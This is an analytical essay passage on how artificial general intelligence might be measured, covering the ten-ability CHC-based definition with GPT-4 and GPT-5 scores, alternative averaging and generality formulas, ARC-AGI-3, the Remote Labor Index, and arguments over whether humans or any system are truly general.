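*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without consulting the literature on human intelligence tests. Hendrycks and his co-authors started from that literature, borrowing the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which draws on more than a century of factor analysis. In factor analysis, researchers give many people many tests and look for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who remember long lists of words also remember long lists of digits, but are no better than others at rotating shapes in their heads, the two memory tests probably depend on one ability and rotation on another. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, a set of broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

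The definition uses ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total. The table gives a sample task for each, with the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find a battery's warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
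| Mathematics | Work out how many pens Janet has after buying several bags | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Judge whether a shopper knows that the crisps in her can are mouldy | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of somebody met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
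| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a recorded talk | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Some versions of the scores give GPT-5 58%.

Each ability's ten points are divided among several narrower abilities. Speech recognition, for example, is worth four of the points for auditory processing, and musical judgement is worth one. A program that transcribed speech perfectly and did nothing else would therefore score 4%, and a chess engine would presumably score 0%.

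The definition specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to raise its system's score by training on the questions. It also means two graders may give the same system different scores.

The definition scores abilities, such as memory, reasoning and perception, that people need in domains as different as chess, tenancy law and hairdressing. It therefore measures breadth of domain indirectly, on the assumption that a system with all ten abilities could cope with most of the domains an educated adult can. But several of the abilities, such as general knowledge and mathematics, consist largely of what a system has already learned. The most direct tests of whether it can learn something new are those for long-term memory storage (ten points), inferring rules from examples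 (four) and adapting to feedback (one). GPT-5 got two of these 15 points. If the test of generality is the ability to learn, its overall score of 57% probably overstates how general it is.

No item tests what the system's goal is. The closest is planning, which is worth one point, but the examiner supplies the goal. In one example, the system has to plan a 14-day trip to London, Bucharest and Reykjavik using only direct flights, and meet a friend in Bucharest near the end. A paperclip maximizer could score 100% if it expected that taking the test would lead to more paperclips. The chess robot described by Omohundro, one of the paper's co-authors, would also count as an AGI if it had the ten abilities. The paper uses a separate term, "self-sustaining AI", for a system that can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, and says such a system could arrive before or after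 AGI.

### The missing points, and the models of 2026

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, another of the co-authors, and a journalist examined where GPT-5 lost points. They expected ordinary engineering to close every gap except long-term memory storage. A model's parameters do not change after training, so what it learns in one session is gone in the next. Developers can partly hide this by giving the model a very long text to work from, such as all its earlier conversations, but Khoja and Hiscott thought this would not work over weeks or months. They expected a real solution to take a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024.

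Poor vision accounts for some of the other lost points. Leading models did 15 to 40 points better on a visual IQ test when they received the puzzles as text descriptions instead of images. An engineer also found that enlarging the puzzles in another test, without changing their logic, made models do much worse. The models could often do the reasoning but couldn't see the puzzle properly. Poor vision can therefore lower a system's scores for reasoning and working memory as well as for visual processing, so the ten scores are less separate than they appear in the table.

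Vision was improving quickly. On part of a spatial reasoning test, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5, released 15 months later, scored 70.8%. People averaged 88.9%. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model with a total score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

Nobody appears to have published a total score for a 2026 model. In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the scores on the best-known measure of how close AI is to AGI are more than a year out of date.

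After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition or a test, and warns against adding together the achievements of different systems. Within days of these statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but a stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra had only formalised and checked it.

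### What an average hides

Suppose a system gets full marks for nine abilities and zero for the tenth. The definition uses the arithmetic mean of the ten scores, so the system gets 90%. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the scores, would be 0% because one score is zero.

The better choice depends on whether the nine strengths can make up for the missing ability. An office assistant that couldn't hear would still be useful in most jobs, but one that couldn't form new memories would have to relearn its job every morning. *A Definition of AGI* acknowledges this problem, compares the second case to amnesia, and recommends publishing all ten scores along with the total.

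Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to put the objection into a single number. He uses a family of averages that includes both of these:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Each s is the score for one ability, between 0 and 1, and p determines how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the weakest abilities. Fourati's measure is the average of M over all values of p from −1 to 1.

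| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

The last column can be approximated from the others. Between p = 1 and p = 0.5, GPT-5's score averages about (58 + 50) / 2 = 54. The averages for the next three intervals are 33, 8 and 0, and the average of all four is 23.75.

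GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero, because it scored zero for memory storage. Fourati gets 16% because he replaces every zero with one millionth to keep the formula from breaking down. Using one hundredth instead would raise GPT-5's score on his overall measure from 24% to about 36%. No test with a few dozen questions could distinguish a millionth of an adult's ability from a hundredth, so the 24% figure is much less exact than it looks.

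Fourati's method is better at identifying which improvements matter most. In one calculation, he raises GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 30% and leaves the other nine scores unchanged. The arithmetic mean rises by three points, while the geometric mean rises from 16% to about 55%. He also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support for his method, because the same percentage can mean different things on different tests.

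Averages can also hide which tasks a system fails. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that researchers should stop trying to measure intelligence, which has no settled definition, and measure generality directly. They start with a system's expected performance across a range of tasks, then add a measure of how its successes are spread over levels of difficulty:

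generality = 1 / S

S² is the sum of the squared differences between each solved task's difficulty and the average difficulty of the solved tasks. If there are four tasks of difficulty 1, 2, 3 and 4, a system that solves tasks 1 and 2 has S² = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and a generality of 1.41. A system that solves tasks 1 and 4 has S² = 2.25 + 2.25 = 4.5 and a generality of 0.47. Both solve half the tasks, but the first is more predictable because it solves every task up to a certain difficulty.

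The formula gives misleading results when the systems' averages differ. A system that solved all four tasks would have S² = 5 and a generality of 0.45, lower than the score of either system that solved only two. The measure can therefore compare systems with similar averages, but it can't replace the average.

### Other yardsticks

Morris and colleagues' grid of breadth and depth avoids the problem of a single total score. But the grid is coarse, with only two columns for breadth, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that it sets requirements for future tests without supplying the tests. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel divide generality more finely, into five degrees, but their grades depend on the grader's judgement.

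Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, whose authors include Morris and Legg, also lists ten faculties, but its list differs and includes attention, social cognition and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. The AI and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions. A profile would then show what percentage of people the system beats at each faculty, with no overall score. Separate tests would be needed for the system's tendencies, such as its willingness to take risks and how well its values match people's. The main obstacle is that almost no good tests exist yet for several faculties, including learning.

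In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew and how much practice it had. Suppose two programs become equally good at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 hands and the other after two million. Unless the first program's makers had built in knowledge of similar games, Chollet's measure would rank it much higher, while a table of final skill levels would score the two equally.

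ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, applies this idea. A system enters an unfamiliar environment without instructions and has to work out how the environment works and what the goal is. When the test came out in March 2026, people scored 100% and the leading AI models scored below 1%, according to *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026). By September, GPT-6 Astra was scoring 62.7% with the foundation's standard software. With software that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next, it scored 99.9%. On 96% of the levels, it also needed fewer actions than the median person.

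Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the higher figure to the harness, the software around the model. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends scoring the whole system anyway, because that is what people use. It concedes that, oddly, a model would then become more intelligent whenever somebody improved its harness, like a person who picks up a calculator. The calculator comparison seems too harsh in Astra's case, because the better harness let the model keep its own earlier reasoning, and a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also do badly.

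The foundation itself warns that a perfect score would not prove that a system is an AGI. The environments are new to the system, but they are still games whose designers decided which actions are possible. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore good evidence of fast learning inside closed domains, but weaker evidence about the real world.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real, paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Astra, which could learn almost any ARC-AGI-3 game, therefore failed at roughly four out of five freelance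 projects.

The index measures depth as well as breadth, because it requires professional quality. A system that could do a passable amateur job on every project would score close to zero. *A Definition of AGI* deliberately leaves out economic value, on the grounds that a narrow product can earn billions of dollars, as the iPhone has.

### Whether anything is general

All measures of AGI based on human abilities assume that humans are general. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) reject that assumption in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. Their co-author Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has also argued the point in public. The paper calls the usual reasoning circular, because people define generality by what humans can do and then use humans as the example of it. It argues that evolution made humans good at the tasks their survival depended on,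 such as moving around and recognising objects, and that humans think they are general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever. Carlsen is excellent by human standards, but programs that are not especially hard to write play far better. They conclude that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen is only less bad than the rest. They also point out that some animals have abilities that people lack or have only weakly, such as navigating by echolocation.

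Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Legg and Hutter's score measures universal intelligence. Hassabis called brains "extremely general" and argued that the human brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that humans have neither kind of intelligence, because real people have limited time, memory and attention and can learn only a minute fraction of all possible functions.

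The critics are right that nobody has unlimited memory, and the no-free-lunch theorems rule out a learner that does well at everything. But a system can be general in the ordinary sense if it can learn a great many domains, even if it isn't good at everything and can't learn everything. A tiny fraction of all possible functions is enough to include medicine, plumbing, algebra and chess, because most of the others are noise.

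Carlsen's losses to computers show a limit on depth, not breadth. Evolution didn't prepare anyone for chess, but he learned it, and he could also learn to keep a shop. Stockfish plays much better chess but could not learn anything else. The echolocation example is more relevant because it concerns a whole skill, but some blind people have learned to detect obstacles by listening to the echoes of their tongue clicks, and engineers have built sonar. In the real-world domain, building a tool is as legitimate as using one's ears, and people who wanted better chess than Carlsen's wrote Stockfish.

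Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system could adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns, much as Chollet would. This system is broader than the one most definitions of AGI describe, so they object largely to the word "general". They argue that the word matters because it names the aim of a whole field, and researchers who think humans are general will set out to copy humans. This is a fair criticism of the ten-ability definition, which gives no credit for abilities beyond those of a well-educated adult, such as AlphaFold's skill with proteins.

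They also advise engineers to build specialists, for much the same reasons Drexler gave with his example of race cars and buses. They doubt that one AI will ever be the best at both folding proteins and folding laundry, unless it is divided internally into specialised parts. Building specialists may well be the most efficient way to get the best performance at a given task, but that doesn't affect whether a system that could do both would be more general.

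### Objections to a single scale

One can accept that some minds are more general than others and still doubt that a number can measure how general a mind is. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but argue that there is no principled way to list all the possible goals and environments and decide how much each should count. One formula might score a system's intelligence at 3.56, while another that is about equally plausible might give it a completely different score.

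GPT-5's overall score of 57% depends on weighting all ten abilities equally. It would score 100% if only mathematics counted and 0% if only memory storage did. *A Definition of AGI* accepts that other weightings could be reasonable.

A comparison between two systems can be more reliable than their scores. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. The weights decide the ranking when each system is better at something. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that a self-driving car could not submit a valid chess move even if somebody held a board up to its camera, and that the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall. Arguing about which of the two is more general would be pointless. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant that both are narrower than a human "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Their objection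 to ranking all minds on a single scale therefore leaves the distinction between narrow and general systems in place.

They expect AI to remain "strange", combining superhuman skill with mistakes that few people would make. One absurd mistake is therefore poor evidence that a system lacks general intelligence, and a high IQ test score doesn't reliably show that it has it, because the link between such tests and wider ability is known only in humans. The same caution applies to the ten abilities, because researchers identified them by using factor analysis to find which skills go together in people, and machines may combine skills differently. GPT-5, for example, got full marks for reading, writing and mathematics but none for storing new memories, a combination that would suggest brain damage in a person.

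*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) reaches a related conclusion mathematically. It proves that a claim of generality has no meaning until somebody specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them and what resources the system may use. It also proves that a very small change in the mix of tasks can disqualify a system as an AGI. For example, if the standard is success on 95% of tasks and a system meets it exactly, the system no longer qualifies when the tasks it fails become slightly more common and its success rate drops to 94.9%.

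This fragility comes from the cut-off. Shifting 1% of the weight from some tasks to others changes an average success rate by at most one percentage point. Majumdar's result is a problem for anyone who treats AGI as a line that a system crosses on a particular day, but it barely weakens the claim that one system is much broader than another on a stated set of tasks.

### Whether breadth and depth vary independently

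AlphaGo has great depth but hardly any breadth. If breadth and depth can vary independently, there should also be systems with great breadth and little depth. Insects may seem to be an example, because they find food, escape predators and reproduce in a changing physical world with very little intelligence. By this reasoning, insects are much more general than AlphaGo, which would fail at all these things.

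AlphaGo works well as a test case, but insects don't. Living in the physical world is different from being able to learn new domains, as the self-driving car shows. Evolution supplied most of what an insect can do, and insects can fail badly when they meet something new. Male jewel beetles in Australia try to mate with discarded beer bottles, which resemble large females. An insect has more than one domain, so it is broader than AlphaGo but far narrower than a person.

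A ten-year-old child is a better example. The child can begin to learn cooking, chess, a foreign language or the rules of a shop, but is not yet good at most of them. Among machines, the ChatGPT of 2023 came close to this description, judging by its place on Morris and colleagues' grid.

Breadth and depth can't be completely independent, because a system's breadth depends on the level of performance required. A system with no depth in any domain would also have no breadth. GPT-5 scored above zero on nine of the ten abilities, but it got at least 40% of the available points on eight and at least 90% on only three. Its breadth on this list is therefore nine, eight or three, depending on the standard.

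In practice, breadth and depth have also tended to grow together. *A Definition of AGI* cites two studies that found the abilities of various AI systems to be highly correlated with the amount of computation used to train them. A larger language model is usually better than a smaller one at many subjects.

How much depth a system can reach without breadth depends on the domain. AlphaGo could become one of the best Go players in the world without knowing anything else, but a system that knew only about shelves and prices could not become a very good shopkeeper.
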